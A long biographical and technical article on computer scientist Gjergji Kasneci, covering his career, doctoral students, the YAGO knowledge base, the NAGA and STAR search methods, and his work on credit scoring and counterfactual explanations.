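# Gjergji Kasneci: career and work

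## Career, collaborators and students

Gjergji Kasneci (born 1980) is a computer scientist and Professor of Responsible Data Science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). He studies the transparency, robustness and fairness of machine-learning systems. As a doctoral student, he helped build YAGO, a large collection of machine-readable facts. He later spent five years as chief technology officer of SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau.

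Kasneci wrote almost all of his published work with others. His CV on the chair's website, TUM's *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*, lists thirteen selected publications. All have co-authors, and he is first author of three. In computer science, the person who did most of the work is usually listed first, while a supervisor tends to be listed last. Kasneci is listed last on most of the selected papers since 2018.

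### From Marburg to Potsdam, 2005–2014

Kasneci received an MSc in computer science and mathematics from the University of Marburg in 2005, according to his entry in the university's directory of professors and TUM's page *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*. He then joined the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, where he specialised in graph-based mining, information retrieval and semantic search, which uses the meaning of a query and not just its words.

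This kind of search needs a knowledge base, also called a knowledge graph, which is a machine-readable collection of facts about things and the relations between them. Each fact links an entity to another entity or a value through a relation, as in "Albert Einstein, born in, Ulm". With enough of these facts, a program can list the physicists born in Ulm even if no web page contains such a list. An ordinary keyword search could only return pages containing both the words "physicist" and "Ulm".

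Gerhard Weikum, of the databases and information systems department at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, supervised Kasneci's doctorate. Kasneci, Weikum and Fabian Suchanek published YAGO in 2007, and the paper won a test-of-time award in 2018. In Saarbrücken, Kasneci also wrote with Maya Ramanath, Mauro Sozio and Shady Elbassuoni, whom the project page for *NAGA*, their search engine at the institute, lists as co-authors in 2009.

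Kasneci defended his Doctor of Engineering thesis, *Searching and Ranking in Entity-Relationship Graphs* (2009), at Saarland University on 21 December 2009, with Jens Dittrich as second reviewer. The abstract in the university library's record starts from the idea that the Web could become the world's most comprehensive knowledge base. TUM's research portal entry, *Gjergji Kasneci*, gives the subject of his PhD as "Management and Data Science", which is hard to reconcile with the thesis and its title page.

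Kasneci then spent two years as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, where he worked on probabilistic inference over knowledge bases. Statements that a program gathers from the Web are often wrong, and one site may contradict another. Probabilistic inference calculates how likely each statement is to be true, given the other statements and the reliability of their sources.

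In 2011 he moved to the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam as a senior researcher and led its web mining group until 2014. TUM describes the group's focus as the scalable representation, disambiguation and retrieval of entities on the Web. Disambiguation means deciding, for instance, whether "Paris" on a page refers to the French capital, a town in Texas or a person. In 2013 he published a paper with Maximilian Jenders and Felix Naumann on analysing and predicting which tweets go viral. He was also a principal investigator in Stratosphere, a research unit of the German Research Foundation on processing very large data sets, where his project was to write a library for analytics and mining.

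### SCHUFA and Tübingen, 2014–2023

Kasneci left full-time research in mid-2014 for SCHUFA Holding AG in Wiesbaden. SCHUFA collects data, much of it from banks and other businesses, about how people in Germany handle loans, accounts and bills, and gives those businesses information about prospective customers. Its best-known product is the credit score, an estimate of how likely a person is to meet payment obligations. A bank may check the score before granting a loan, and a phone company may check it before signing a contract.

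A machine-learning model, a program whose rules come from examples rather than from a programmer, can produce such a score. The training procedure takes the records of many past borrowers, including whether each one repaid, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its estimates fit those outcomes. The model can then produce an estimate for a new applicant. It may be accurate but hard to explain, because nobody chose the individual rules, and it may reproduce any unfairness in the old records.

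SCHUFA hired Kasneci to manage its innovation and strategic analysis area. According to the University of Tübingen's *Prof. Dr. Gjergji Kasneci*, he became chief technology officer in April 2017 and held that post until April 2022. He seems to have kept the innovation division after the promotion, since the March 2018 press release *SCHUFA und Universität Tübingen kooperieren bei KI-Forschung* (Karbe, 2018) gives him both titles. Neither university gives a date for his departure from SCHUFA, only for the end of the technology post.

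The press release announced his return to academic work. Under a contract signed that week, SCHUFA seconded him to the University of Tübingen, initially for five years, to build his own research group on a company-funded professorship. He led this group, Data Science and Analytics, from 2018 to 2023. In 2019 the university made him an honorary professor, a title that in Germany normally goes to someone whose main job is outside the university. For about four years he was both chief technology officer of a credit bureau and head of an academic group working on fair and explainable machine learning.

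Klaus Broelemann was one of Kasneci's most regular co-authors in these years. He co-wrote eight of the papers that the University of Tübingen lists under 2019 to 2022, beginning with a two-author paper on decision trees designed to be both accurate and transparent. Hamed Jalali wrote several papers with Kasneci on the more mathematical problem of combining the predictions of many statistical models, each trained on only part of the data.

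The other regular co-author was Enkelejda Kasneci, a computer scientist who works on eye tracking and on technology for learning. According to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Enkelejda Kasneci*, she took her doctorate at Tübingen in 2013, headed its Perception Engineering Lab from 2015 and was Professor for Human-Computer Interaction there from December 2019 to July 2022. Much of what they published together at Tübingen used eye-movement data. One of their data sets combines the eye movements of people sitting an IQ test with their test results and social background. Their paper with David Geisler and Nora Castner on classifying gaze paths won the best-paper award at the main eye-tracking symposium in 2020.

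### Teaching at Tübingen

Kasneci taught master's students, with a lecture each winter and a seminar each summer. The lecture, *Data Mining and Probabilistic Reasoning*, was worth three credits, or 90 hours of work, including 30 hours in class, and ended with a written exam. According to the University of Tübingen's handbook entry, it covered the basics of probability, statistics and information theory, then classification, clustering, link analysis and inference in graphical models, which diagram how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It last ran in the winter of 2022.

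The University of Tübingen's online course descriptions show how his interests changed. His first seminar, in summer 2018, resembled his Cambridge work. It covered how to infer the correct value when sources disagree and how to work out which sources are reliable. A year later the seminar was about fairness and causality. Students read the competing mathematical definitions of fairness and the impossibility theorems, which prove that some of those definitions cannot all hold at once. The announcement listed credit scoring first among the applications, ahead of college admissions and the prediction of reoffending. From 2020 on, the summer seminar covered explainability as well as fairness. In winter 2020/21 he added fairness and explainability to his lecture course, which had followed a fairly standard data-mining syllabus.

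The seminars served partly to introduce students to research. In 2020 students had to complete small projects and present their findings, and by 2022 the topic list consisted largely of open questions. One was whether it makes sense to explain a model's individual decisions when the data keep changing. Several others concerned counterfactual explanations, which state what change in the input would have changed a model's decision ("with one credit card fewer, you would have got the loan"). According to the University of Tübingen, two workshop papers came out of the projects, one from the summer of 2020 and one from the summer of 2021. Both were on methods that score how much each input contributed to a model's output.

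### Munich since 2023

TUM appointed Kasneci to its professorship for Responsible Data Science on 1 April 2023, about five years after the secondment began. The post is in the School of Social Sciences and Technology, with a second affiliation in the School of Computation, Information and Technology. He is also a core member of the Munich Data Science Institute. TUM still lists the Tübingen honorary professorship among his outside positions.

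The chair gives AI safety as its primary mission on its website, TUM's *Our Research Focus in Responsible Data Science*. It still studies older subjects such as explanation, privacy and AI for finance, but its emphasis on large language models is new since the Tübingen years. These are machine-learning models, such as those behind ChatGPT, trained on very large amounts of text to process and produce language. The chair studies, among other things, how factually reliable they are and how attackers can mislead them.

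Besides holding his chair, Kasneci is Vice Dean Information Officer in the School of Social Sciences and Technology. He is also founder and spokesperson of AI in Finance, a focus topic of the Munich Data Science Institute. The institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Finance* describes a programme that conducts research on topics such as risk management, fraud detection and automated trading, offers courses to finance professionals, and explains digital finance to the public. The institute also lists Ibrahim Karasu, a managing director of the Association of German Banks, as a founder, so the programme is a joint venture with the industry. Since 2024, Kasneci has also received funding from Creditreform, a German credit agency, for research on synthetic data about companies' environmental, social and governance records.

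He leads the AI in Education Lab with Enkelejda Kasneci, who moved to TUM before him and now holds the professorship for Human-Centered Technologies for Learning. The IT-Stiftung Esslingen, a foundation, has supported the lab with 600,000 euros since 2023. That year, the two also collaborated with a much larger group on a paper about the opportunities and risks of large language models for education, with her as first author and him as last.

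Kasneci gave a talk called "Blueprints for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" at the University of Tokyo in June 2025 and again at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore in August 2026. He spoke to the European Central Bank in June 2023 about using generative AI to produce counterfactual explanations. In February 2025 he sat on the examination board for Italy's first national doctorates in AI for Society.

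Kasneci's Munich co-authors are mostly members of his own group. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), a joint research centre of the city's two big universities, lists the group's publications on its page *Research Group Gjergji Kasneci*. His most frequent co-author on that list in 2026 is Bardh Prenkaj, with eight joint papers. Prenkaj works on counterfactual explanations for graph data and received a fellowship in 2025 to make such explanations readable for people. Zheyu Zhang, Chenchen Yuan and Yuxiao Li are first authors of several more papers on the list, on subjects from artificial data tables to moral reasoning in language models.

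### Doctoral students

Three people who helped run his Tübingen courses earned their doctorates in the group's first five years. Johannes Haug arrived in October 2018 and finished in September 2022 under Kasneci's supervision. His thesis, "Towards Reliable Machine Learning in Evolving Data Streams", is about models that have to learn from a stream of data whose patterns change over time. He moved to the Bosch Center for Artificial Intelligence the following month, according to the University of Tübingen's *Dr. Johannes Haug*.

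Martin Pawelczyk names Kasneci as his adviser on his website. They worked together on counterfactual explanations and on algorithmic recourse, the steps a person could take to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one. According to the University of Vienna's *Pawelczyk, Martin*, he was a doctoral student at Tübingen from 2018 to 2023 and a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard until 2025, and has been a tenure-track professor in Vienna since February 2026. He now works on AI safety and on how training data shape a model's behaviour.

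The library record of Vadim Borisov's thesis, *Deep Neural Networks and Tabular Data* (2023), lists Kasneci as reviewer and dates the oral examination to 4 May 2023, a month after Kasneci moved to Munich. The thesis examines how well neural networks handle tabular data, the rows and columns in which banks and hospitals keep most of their records, and includes a comparison of more than twenty methods. The record does not list a later post for Borisov.

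Tobias Leemann was a doctoral student under Kasneci at Tübingen and, from June 2023, a visiting researcher at Kasneci's new chair at TUM. He interned at Amazon Web Services in New York in the summer of 2024 and defended his doctorate on 27 March 2025. TUM's *Tobias Leemann* lists his subjects as explainable and privacy-preserving machine learning. Xuan Zhao defended on 30 July 2025. TUM's announcement gives no thesis title, but Zhao and Kasneci had written with six others in 2022 about fairness and European AI regulation.

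The two most recent doctorates are from 2026. Stefan Kraft, a co-author since at least 2021, defended "Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support" on 9 January. In October, Shuo Yang defended a thesis on shortcuts in language models. A shortcut is a superficial pattern that happens to give the right answer in the training data, such as a word that appears mostly in negative reviews. Yang's methods are meant to remove a model's dependence on such patterns without anyone having to label them first.

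## Building YAGO and searching knowledge bases

In the mid-2000s, people still wrote the most reliable knowledge bases by hand. These included WordNet, a Princeton University database that groups English words by meaning, and Cyc, a collection of general knowledge. They were accurate but expensive to extend, and they quickly became outdated. Suchanek, Kasneci and Weikum (2007) pointed out in *YAGO* that none of these collections covered the latest version of Windows or the newest football stars.

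Programs that extracted facts from web pages could in principle cover anything that anyone had written down, but they made too many mistakes for uses such as automated reasoning. KnowItAll, one of the best known, listed Aachen Cathedral as a city. Its accuracy was about 85%, and that of programs that matched patterns in text ranged from 50% to 92%, depending on the relation. These programs had not yet collected many facts either. KnowItAll's reported total was only about 30,000.

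YAGO ("Yet Another Great Ontology", an ontology being a formal knowledge base) avoided this problem by using Wikipedia's categories instead of the text of its articles. Volunteers file most articles under categories, and the article on Zinedine Zidane is in "French football players". From that label alone, a program can infer that Zidane exists, is a football player and is French.

### The data model

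Every fact in YAGO has its own identifier. Here are four facts about Einstein:

```
#1: AlbertEinstein  bornInYear   1879
#2: #1              foundIn      Wikipedia
#3: AlbertEinstein  hasWonPrize  NobelPrize
#4: #3              time         1921
```

Facts #2 and #4 are about other facts. Fact #2 records the source of fact #1, so a user who distrusts a source can leave out everything from it. Fact #4 adds a date to the prize. A database table would need an extra column for the date, which its designer would have to plan in advance.

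YAGO also treats words as entities. The word "Einstein" has one *means* fact linking it to Albert Einstein and another linking it to the musicologist Alfred Einstein. The word "Paris" had 71 meanings in the first version.

In mathematical terms, YAGO is a function from identifiers to facts:

y : I → (I ∪ C ∪ R) × R × (I ∪ C ∪ R)

Here I is the set of fact identifiers, R is the set of relations, and C contains everything else, such as people, classes, words and numbers. Because I also appears on the right-hand side, a fact can have another fact as its subject or object.

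YAGO's model has a few rules for deriving new facts from old ones. If Einstein is a physicist, and physicist is a subclass of scientist, then Einstein is a scientist. Only finitely many facts can follow from a given collection, so a program can always derive them all and check them for contradictions. The only possible contradiction is a loop, such as a class that is a subclass of itself. The same is not true of the most expressive version of OWL, the Web's standard language for such knowledge. But YAGO's model is less expressive, and has no built-in way to mark a fact as false.

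### From Wikipedia categories to classes

Suchanek and colleagues downloaded the English Wikipedia of January 2007, which had 1.6 million articles, and treated each article title as a candidate for an entity. They then had to work out which of an article's categories were classes that the entity belonged to. Einstein's article had 36 categories. "Naturalized citizens of the United States" is a class he belonged to, but "Physics" only names a related subject, and "Articles with unsourced statements" is used to maintain Wikipedia.

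A program split each category name into its main noun (the head) and the words around it, then checked whether the head was plural. Categories with plural heads, such as "citizens", almost always named classes. The team excluded the few housekeeping categories by hand.

The team then had to arrange the classes in a taxonomy. Wikipedia's category hierarchy is organized by theme, so it places Zidane under "Football in France", which is a topic rather than a type of person. The team therefore kept only the lowest categories and attached them to WordNet's hierarchy, where physicist already fell under scientist and scientist under person.

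For "American people in Japan", the steps were as follows:

1. The program split the name into "American", the head "people", and "in Japan".
2. It reduced "people" to the singular, "person".
3. It looked in WordNet for "American person" and found no entry.
4. It looked up "person" alone, which has several senses in WordNet, and took the most frequent one, a human being.
5. It made "American people in Japan" a subclass of that sense.

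The simple method of taking the most frequent sense worked better than the more complex ones the team had tried, including one that considered all of an article's categories together. The team had to correct about a dozen prominent words by hand. One was "capital", whose most frequent sense in WordNet is a financial asset, while in Wikipedia's categories it means the city.

Some categories also indicate a relation. Anyone in "1879 births" was born in 1879, and anything in "Cities in Germany" is located in Germany. Similar patterns gave death years, founding dates, prizes and the years in which books appeared. The program then discarded every fact that mentioned something without its own entity. It dropped Eugene of Savoy's governorship of the Habsburg Netherlands, for example, because Wikipedia had no page with that title. The whole extraction took a few hours.

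### Accuracy and size

No answer key existed for a collection of this kind, so the team asked human judges to assess randomly chosen facts, each shown with a snippet of the relevant Wikipedia article. They assessed 2,160 facts across eleven relations, seven of which are below.

| Relation | Facts in YAGO | Facts judged | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass of | 143,210 | 298 | 97.7% ± 1.6 |
| Member of a class (type) | 1,901,130 | 343 | 94.5% ± 2.4 |
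| Year of birth | 188,128 | 170 | 93.1% ± 3.7 |
| Year of death | 92,607 | 147 | 98.7% ± 1.3 |
| Location | 59,716 | 180 | 98.4% ± 1.5 |
| Founding date | 13,619 | 170 | 90.8% ± 4.3 |
| Prize won | 1,016 | 122 | 98.5% ± 1.6 |

These figures measure agreement with Wikipedia. If an article was wrong, a fact that repeated the mistake still counted as correct. Most of the wrong birth years came from inconsistencies within Wikipedia, such as listing someone born in 1802 under "1805 births".

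The judges also saw only the relations that depended on guesswork. The team left out the material copied straight from WordNet and the links between names and articles because it thought little could go wrong there. YAGO as a whole was therefore probably more accurate than the table suggests. Still, an error rate of 5.5% on 1.9 million class memberships means roughly 100,000 mistakes.

YAGO had about 5 million facts, compared with 2.2 million in Cyc, which was not publicly available, and 306,000 in OpenCyc, Cyc's public version. The comparison somewhat overstates YAGO's lead because, by the paper's own counts, about 3 million of its facts connect entities to names or web addresses and another 1.9 million are class memberships. Only about 370,000 were facts about when people were born, where places are or who won what. YAGO's great advantage was that it covered about 900,000 individual people,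 places and works.

Suchanek, Kasneci and Weikum published a longer journal version, *YAGO*, in 2008. It added facts from infoboxes, the summary tables in Wikipedia articles, and brought the total to 15 million facts about 1.7 million entities. Infoboxes are messier than categories, so the team introduced type checking, which compares each new fact with what YAGO already contains. For example, a birth year must belong to a person. If a fact failed the check, the program could reject it or add a missing class membership that made it fit. Precision stayed at 95%.

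### NAGA: ranking the answers

Kasneci's own doctoral work was about searching such a collection. In NAGA ("Not Another Google Answer"), published in 2008, a query is a set of facts with blanks. To find physicists born in the same year as Max Planck, a user asks for an *x* who is a physicist and was born in year *y*, where *y* is also Planck's year of birth. NAGA then searches the knowledge base for every set of facts that fits.

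A query may have thousands of answers, so their order matters. The 2007 report on NAGA from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics sets out three criteria for ranking them. Confidence is the probability that the facts are true. Informativeness is how important an answer is to the question. Compactness favours short connections. For example, Einstein and Niels Bohr are better linked by the Nobel Prize in physics, which both won, than by Tom Cruise, who is a vegetarian like Einstein and was born in the year Bohr died.

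For each part *q* of the query, a candidate answer *g* gets the score

P(q | g) = β · P_conf(q | g) + (1 − β) · P_info(q | g)

and NAGA multiplies the scores of the parts. Compactness needs no term of its own, because every extra fact in a chain multiplies the score by another number below one. For informativeness, the team used a search engine. To judge how prominent Einstein is among physicists, they divided the number of pages containing both "Albert Einstein" and "physicist" by the number containing "physicist".

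When the weight β is 1, only confidence counts, and a search for physicists puts obscure ones at the top because it is as certain that they were physicists as it is for famous ones. With β = 0.5, the first three results are Einstein, Bohr and Planck.

Kasneci's thesis contains the fullest test of NAGA. About 20 students graded each of the top ten results for 85 questions, from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (highly relevant). The scores were calculated with a standard measure that gives more credit for good answers near the top of the list, with 100% for a perfect order. On 55 questions from a public competition, NAGA scored 92.8% and Google 75.9%. On 12 harder questions that combined several pieces of information, NAGA scored 91.0% and Google 38.2%.

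The comparison was hardly fair, as the thesis partly acknowledges. The team chose questions that NAGA's relations could express and translated them by hand into its query language, while Google received them in plain English. Google did have the advantage of searching the whole Web.

The comparison with BANKS, an earlier system for searching databases, is a better test of the ranking because the team ran the BANKS scoring formula inside NAGA on the same facts. The BANKS formula scored 87.9% on the competition questions, and its margin of error overlaps with NAGA's. NAGA's advantage was clearer for the first answer, where it scored 84.4% against 69.5% for the BANKS formula. The BANKS formula favours entities with many links, so it put Einstein first in a list of politicians.

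NAGA could also be slow. On the project page, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics warned users that a search for a physicist called "Paris" would make the engine check all 71 meanings of the word against thousands of physicists.

### STAR: connecting several entities

Some questions ask how known people or things are related, rather than asking for a missing name or fact. In one of the team's examples, the question is what connects Angela Merkel, the mathematician Richard Courant, the computer scientist Jim Gray and the Dalai Lama. A good answer is that all four have doctorates from German universities, two of them honorary.

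A knowledge base can be treated as a graph, with entities as points and facts as the lines between them. The answer to a query is then a tree, a set of lines that connects all the queried entities without loops. *STAR* (Kasneci, Ramanath and colleagues, 2008) gives each YAGO fact with confidence *c* a weight of −log *c*, so doubtful facts have higher weights. Finding the tree with the lowest total weight is the Steiner tree problem, for which no known method is both exact and fast on large graphs.

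STAR finds a rough tree quickly and then improves it. Take Max Planck, Arnold Schwarzenegger and Germany:

1. STAR follows only class links upwards from each of the three until the paths meet. Planck and Schwarzenegger meet at "person", and a longer path connects Germany to them.
2. It cuts the most expensive stretch of the tree, between Germany and "person". The tree falls into two pieces, and STAR looks for the cheapest path that joins them again, which may start and end at different points.
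3. It does the same with the stretch between Schwarzenegger and "physicist".
4. It stops when no cut leads to a cheaper tree.

In *STAR*, the published version, Kasneci, Ramanath and colleagues (2009) proved that for *n* entities, the tree's total weight is at most about 4 log *n* + 4 times that of the best tree. This guarantee is loose. With three entities, it allows a tree twelve times the weight of the best one, while an older method, DNH, guarantees at most one and a third times.

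STAR did much better than that in practice. Kasneci tested it on part of a database of computer science publications, with 60 random queries of three entities each. The best possible trees had an average weight of 0.58, and the exact method took 33 seconds to find them. STAR's trees averaged 0.61 and took 0.6 seconds, while DNH's averaged 0.70 and took 5.4 seconds. On film data STAR was still the fastest, but its trees were slightly worse than DNH's.

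The full YAGO graph, with 14 million facts, was too big for the computer's memory. STAR took 12 seconds on average to connect three entities, while the improved version of BANKS took 104. For six entities, STAR took 16 seconds and BANKS took 385, even though the team left out the queries that BANKS failed to finish within half an hour.

In a further run in the 2008 report, Kasneci and colleagues stopped STAR from using the class links in its first step. It then needed 134 seconds for three entities, slightly more than the original BANKS. So nearly all of STAR's speed gain in finding a single best tree came from the taxonomy that YAGO had taken from WordNet.

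None of these tests measured whether people found the trees interesting. The last part of the thesis addresses that question with a method called MING. Given Planck, Einstein and Bohr, MING is meant to return a small network showing that all three were physicists and Nobel laureates, and to avoid trivial links such as a birthplace shared with a fourth person.

### Uncertain facts and viral tweets

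NAGA's treatment of doubtful facts was simple. If a fact *f* came from the sources s₁ to sₙ, its confidence was

c(f) = (1/n) Σ acc(f, sᵢ) · tr(sᵢ)

where *acc* is the estimated accuracy of the extraction and *tr* is the trust in the source. The team set the trust to 1 throughout, because the sources so far were reliable. The formula has an odd consequence. If one source supports a fact at 0.9 and a second supports it at 0.6, the confidence falls to 0.75, although the fact now has more support than before.

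Kasneci's work on probabilistic inference over knowledge bases at Microsoft Research addressed this kind of problem. In such methods, a source that often agrees with well-supported statements can gain trust, which makes its other statements more credible.

His research in Potsdam moved further from YAGO. The 2013 paper on viral tweets examined which features of a tweet and its author are associated with frequent retweeting, and used them to predict it. Credit scoring also predicts an outcome from a list of features.

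### The award and YAGO's later versions

YAGO won the Seoul Test of Time Award in April 2018. The prize goes each year to an older paper from the main academic conference on the Web, and its first winners were Sergey Brin and Larry Page, for their paper on the design of Google (Rijkhoek, 2018, *Gjergji Kasneci receives high-ranking award at Web Conference 2018*).

The conference committee gave its reasons in a press release, IW3C2's *The Web Conference 2018* (2018). It said that YAGO was among the first projects to extract knowledge from Wikipedia on a large scale, and that manual checks of samples had found them very accurate. The committee also credited YAGO with helping to link separate data collections on the Web, including DBpedia, another project that draws on Wikipedia. The paper had 2,468 citations by then.

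In the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *Saarbrücker Max-Planck-Forscher von der World Wide Web Conference für Pionierarbeit geehrt* (2018), Weikum said that many people had called the project hopeless and useless in 2006, but that all the big internet companies now had huge knowledge graphs of their own.

Kasneci worked on the first version of YAGO. YAGO's *Publications* lists him only under YAGO 1, while Suchanek appears under every version. Suchanek is also first author of both main papers on YAGO 1. However, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics lists Kasneci first for a 2006 technical report with almost the same title as the 2007 paper, so he was closely involved from the beginning.

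Other researchers led much of the later work on YAGO. Johannes Hoffart was first author of the main papers on YAGO2, which added information about time and place. Farzaneh Mahdisoltani was first author of the 2015 paper on YAGO3, which drew on Wikipedia in several languages. Thomas Pellissier Tanon was first author for YAGO 4 in 2020, and Suchanek for YAGO 4.5 in 2024. The team at Télécom Paris now publishes YAGO. The latest version on the YAGO website is 4.6, with 39 million entities and 167 million facts.

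Little of the 2007 construction method remains. The facts now come from Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers edit directly, and the top of the taxonomy comes from Schema.org, a vocabulary for labelling web pages. Suchanek, Alam and colleagues (2024) matched the two by hand in *YAGO 4.5*, since only a few dozen classes needed matching. The automatic link to WordNet is gone, but they kept the original strategy of taking facts about individual things from a large outside source and imposing a clean set of top-level classes on them. YAGO 4.6 also still includes facts about facts.

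## Credit scoring at SCHUFA and explainable machine learning at Tübingen

SCHUFA and the University of Tübingen signed the agreement for Kasneci's professorship on 20 March 2018, and SCHUFA committed €1.25 million to it over five years. The post was one of the university's "Industry on Campus" professorships, which bring company specialists to Tübingen to work on basic questions that come up before a technology goes into commercial use.

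In Karbe's press release, Kasneci said that artificial intelligence was playing a growing part in SCHUFA's business, which raised questions about accuracy, non-discrimination and transparency. He wanted answers that were scientifically sound and easy to understand, and he hoped that independent research would contribute to a factual debate. The university said that its freedom of research always remained the basis of such partnerships.

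Kasneci had already worked on explainable machine learning in 2016, when he and Thomas Gottron published *Licon*, a scheme for measuring how much each input contributes to the output of a neural network, a model made of many layers of simple calculations. The University of Tübingen dates the cooperation with SCHUFA to 2018–2022, so it seems to have ended a little before the planned five years.

### How a credit score is computed

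In an undated explanation on its website, SCHUFA names two scoring methods, logistic regression and gradient tree boosting. Both learn from past records.

Logistic regression gives each attribute a weight, adds everything up and turns the sum *z* into a probability *p*:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the probability of default is *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) and, with invented weights, *z* = −3 + 0.8 × missed payments + 0.3 × credit cards − 0.1 × years with the bank. Someone with two missed payments, four cards and five years at the bank has *z* = −0.7, which gives a 33% chance of default. With one card fewer, *z* is −1.0 and the chance falls to 27%. A bureau can then convert the probability into a score.

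Anyone who knows the weights can see how each factor affects the prediction. In this example, each further missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, whoever the person is. Most people still find logistic regression hard to understand, and Gigerenzer, Rebitschek and Wagner (2018) noted in *Eine vermessene Gesellschaft braucht Transparenz* that even some specialists do not always find it intuitive.

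Gradient tree boosting combines many decision trees. In each tree, a few yes-or-no questions, such as "More than one missed payment?", lead to a number, and the model adds up the numbers from all the trees. The first tree gives a rough estimate, and the training procedure fits each later tree to the errors that remain, often for hundreds of trees.

A boosted-tree model has no single weight for a credit card. A tree may test the number of cards only after testing the age of the account, so a fourth card can lower a new customer's score and raise a long-standing customer's. Another change may make no difference until it crosses a threshold. A specialist can read any one tree, but nobody can keep track of hundreds at once. Interactions between variables are also a large part of why boosted trees often predict better.

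A bureau could also use a neural network. Vadim Borisov, Kasneci and four other members of the Tübingen group examined that option in their 2022 survey of deep learning on tabular data. According to the summary in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023), they found that neural networks tended to do worse than tree-based methods. They suggested four reasons: the data are often poor, the columns depend on one another in irregular ways, results vary with how the data are prepared, and a few columns may matter far more than the rest.

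That finding is now out of date. The 2025 survey *Representation Learning for Tabular Data* reports that better-designed and better-trained networks often match or beat tree-based methods.

### Finding a realistic alternative

A counterfactual explanation can be found by changing the inputs and seeing when the decision changes, without having to describe the model. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed this approach in 2017 in connection with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions.

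Many methods look for the smallest change that would get an applicant accepted. The trouble is that the changed record may describe a person who hardly exists. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, illustrated this with an invented applicant, a 22-year-old woman without a degree who cannot get credit. Two methods give her different advice:

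| Suggested changes | Total percentile shift | Resembles accepted applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Card debt from $5,000 to $3,500, savings from $200 to $600 | 40 | Yes |
| Monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000, other loans from five to two | 75 | No |

The percentile shift measures how difficult a change is. Someone with $200 in savings is at the 45th percentile, and $600 would put her at the 65th, a shift of 20. The total shift is the sum of the shifts for all the attributes.

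The team presented its own method at the Web Conference in 2020. For this applicant it would work as follows, with codes and distances that are as fictitious as she is:

1. The team trains two neural networks on past records. The encoder compresses each record into a short list of numbers, its code, and the decoder rebuilds the record from the code. Together they form a generative model, called a variational autoencoder, which learns what realistic applicants look like.
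2. The encoder compresses the woman's record into the code (0.4, −1.1).
3. The program picks random codes within a distance of 0.5. The decoder turns each one into a full record, with her age and education unchanged, and the classifier (the model that accepts or refuses people) assesses it. It refuses them all.
4. The program searches the ring between 0.5 and 1. The classifier accepts the code (0.9, −0.6), at a distance of 0.71, and (−0.4, −0.7), at a distance of 0.89.
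5. The program chooses the nearer code, which the decoder turns into a record with $3,500 of card debt and $600 in savings.

In mathematical terms, the program looks for the smallest change δ for which

f(g(m(x) + δ)) ≠ f(x)

where *m* is the encoder, *g* the decoder and *f* the classifier. Because it measures distance between codes, nobody has to decide how far a plumber is from a nurse, or how that compares with $1,000 of debt. If the search leaves the range of codes found in the training data, it stops without an answer. It also needs nothing from the classifier except its decisions, so in principle it works with boosted trees as well as with logistic regression.

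The team tested the method on two public credit data sets. Give Me Some Credit records whether borrowers got into financial distress within two years, and HELOC records whether people repaid a credit line secured on their home. The method's suggestions were more realistic than those of three earlier methods on both data sets. The difference reached 20 percentage points on Give Me Some Credit for one measure, which checks whether a suggestion is an outlier.

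The advice was also harder to follow, since the largest single percentile shift the method required tended to be bigger than with competing methods on both data sets. Percentiles are only a rough guide to effort, because moving up 20 percentiles in income is probably much harder than in savings. These credit tests also used linear classifiers such as logistic regression, so they provide little evidence of how the method performs on boosted trees.

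### CARLA

The advice that a person receives depends heavily on the method behind it, and by 2021 there were many to choose from. Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues (2021), in *CARLA*, released a free software library for comparing them. They ran eleven methods on Give Me Some Credit, on US census data about income, and on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. These are some of their results for Give Me Some Credit, with a neural network as the classifier:

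| Method | Success rate | Needless changes per suggestion | Share that changed age | Accepted among nearest neighbours | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 7% | 0.00 | 29% | 89% | 0.55 |
| DICE | 100% | 0.58 | 27% | 90% | 0.28 |
| Growing Spheres | 100% | 6.64 | 17% | 40% | 0.01 |
| FACE-EPS | 100% | 8.06 | 99% | 99% | 19.44 |
| REVISE | 100% | 9.50 | 97% | 100% | 4.56 |

No method was best on every measure. Growing Spheres, which tries random points at growing distances from the applicant, was almost instant, but the classifier would refuse most of the people near its suggestions. FACE-EPS suggests only records of real people, so its suggestions were realistic, but it was slow.

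The column on age matters most in practice. Age was the only attribute the methods were supposed to leave unchanged, but nearly every suggestion from FACE-EPS and REVISE changed it. REVISE searches among compressed codes, as the 2020 method does, but unlike that method it cannot keep an attribute fixed. The 2020 method was not among the eleven compared, so the comparison does not show how much this ability would have helped.

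*CEL* (2026), a library and benchmark for counterfactual explanations, cites both CARLA and the 2020 method.

### When other people delete their data

Advice is only useful if the model stays much the same. Someone may spend a year paying off a card and then find that the bank has retrained its model. The GDPR can lead to this because it lets people have their data deleted, and a company may then have to retrain without those records.

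Pawelczyk, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, a paper for a 2023 conference, asked how much damage such deletions could do to other people's advice. If *x̌* is the record of someone who has followed the advice, the damage is the change in the model's prediction for that record:

Δ = | f_before(x̌) − f_after(x̌) |

The advice fails if this change takes the person back below the threshold.

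To find the worst case, a program deletes each training record in turn, retrains the model and measures the effect on the advice. It permanently removes the record whose deletion does the most harm, then repeats the search. The team tried this on HELOC and on data about US law students. With a linear model, five deletions were enough to invalidate up to 95% of the advice. With a very wide, idealised neural network, it took about nine. The paper's abstract, however, gives a figure of two deletions, and its introduction says that one can be enough.

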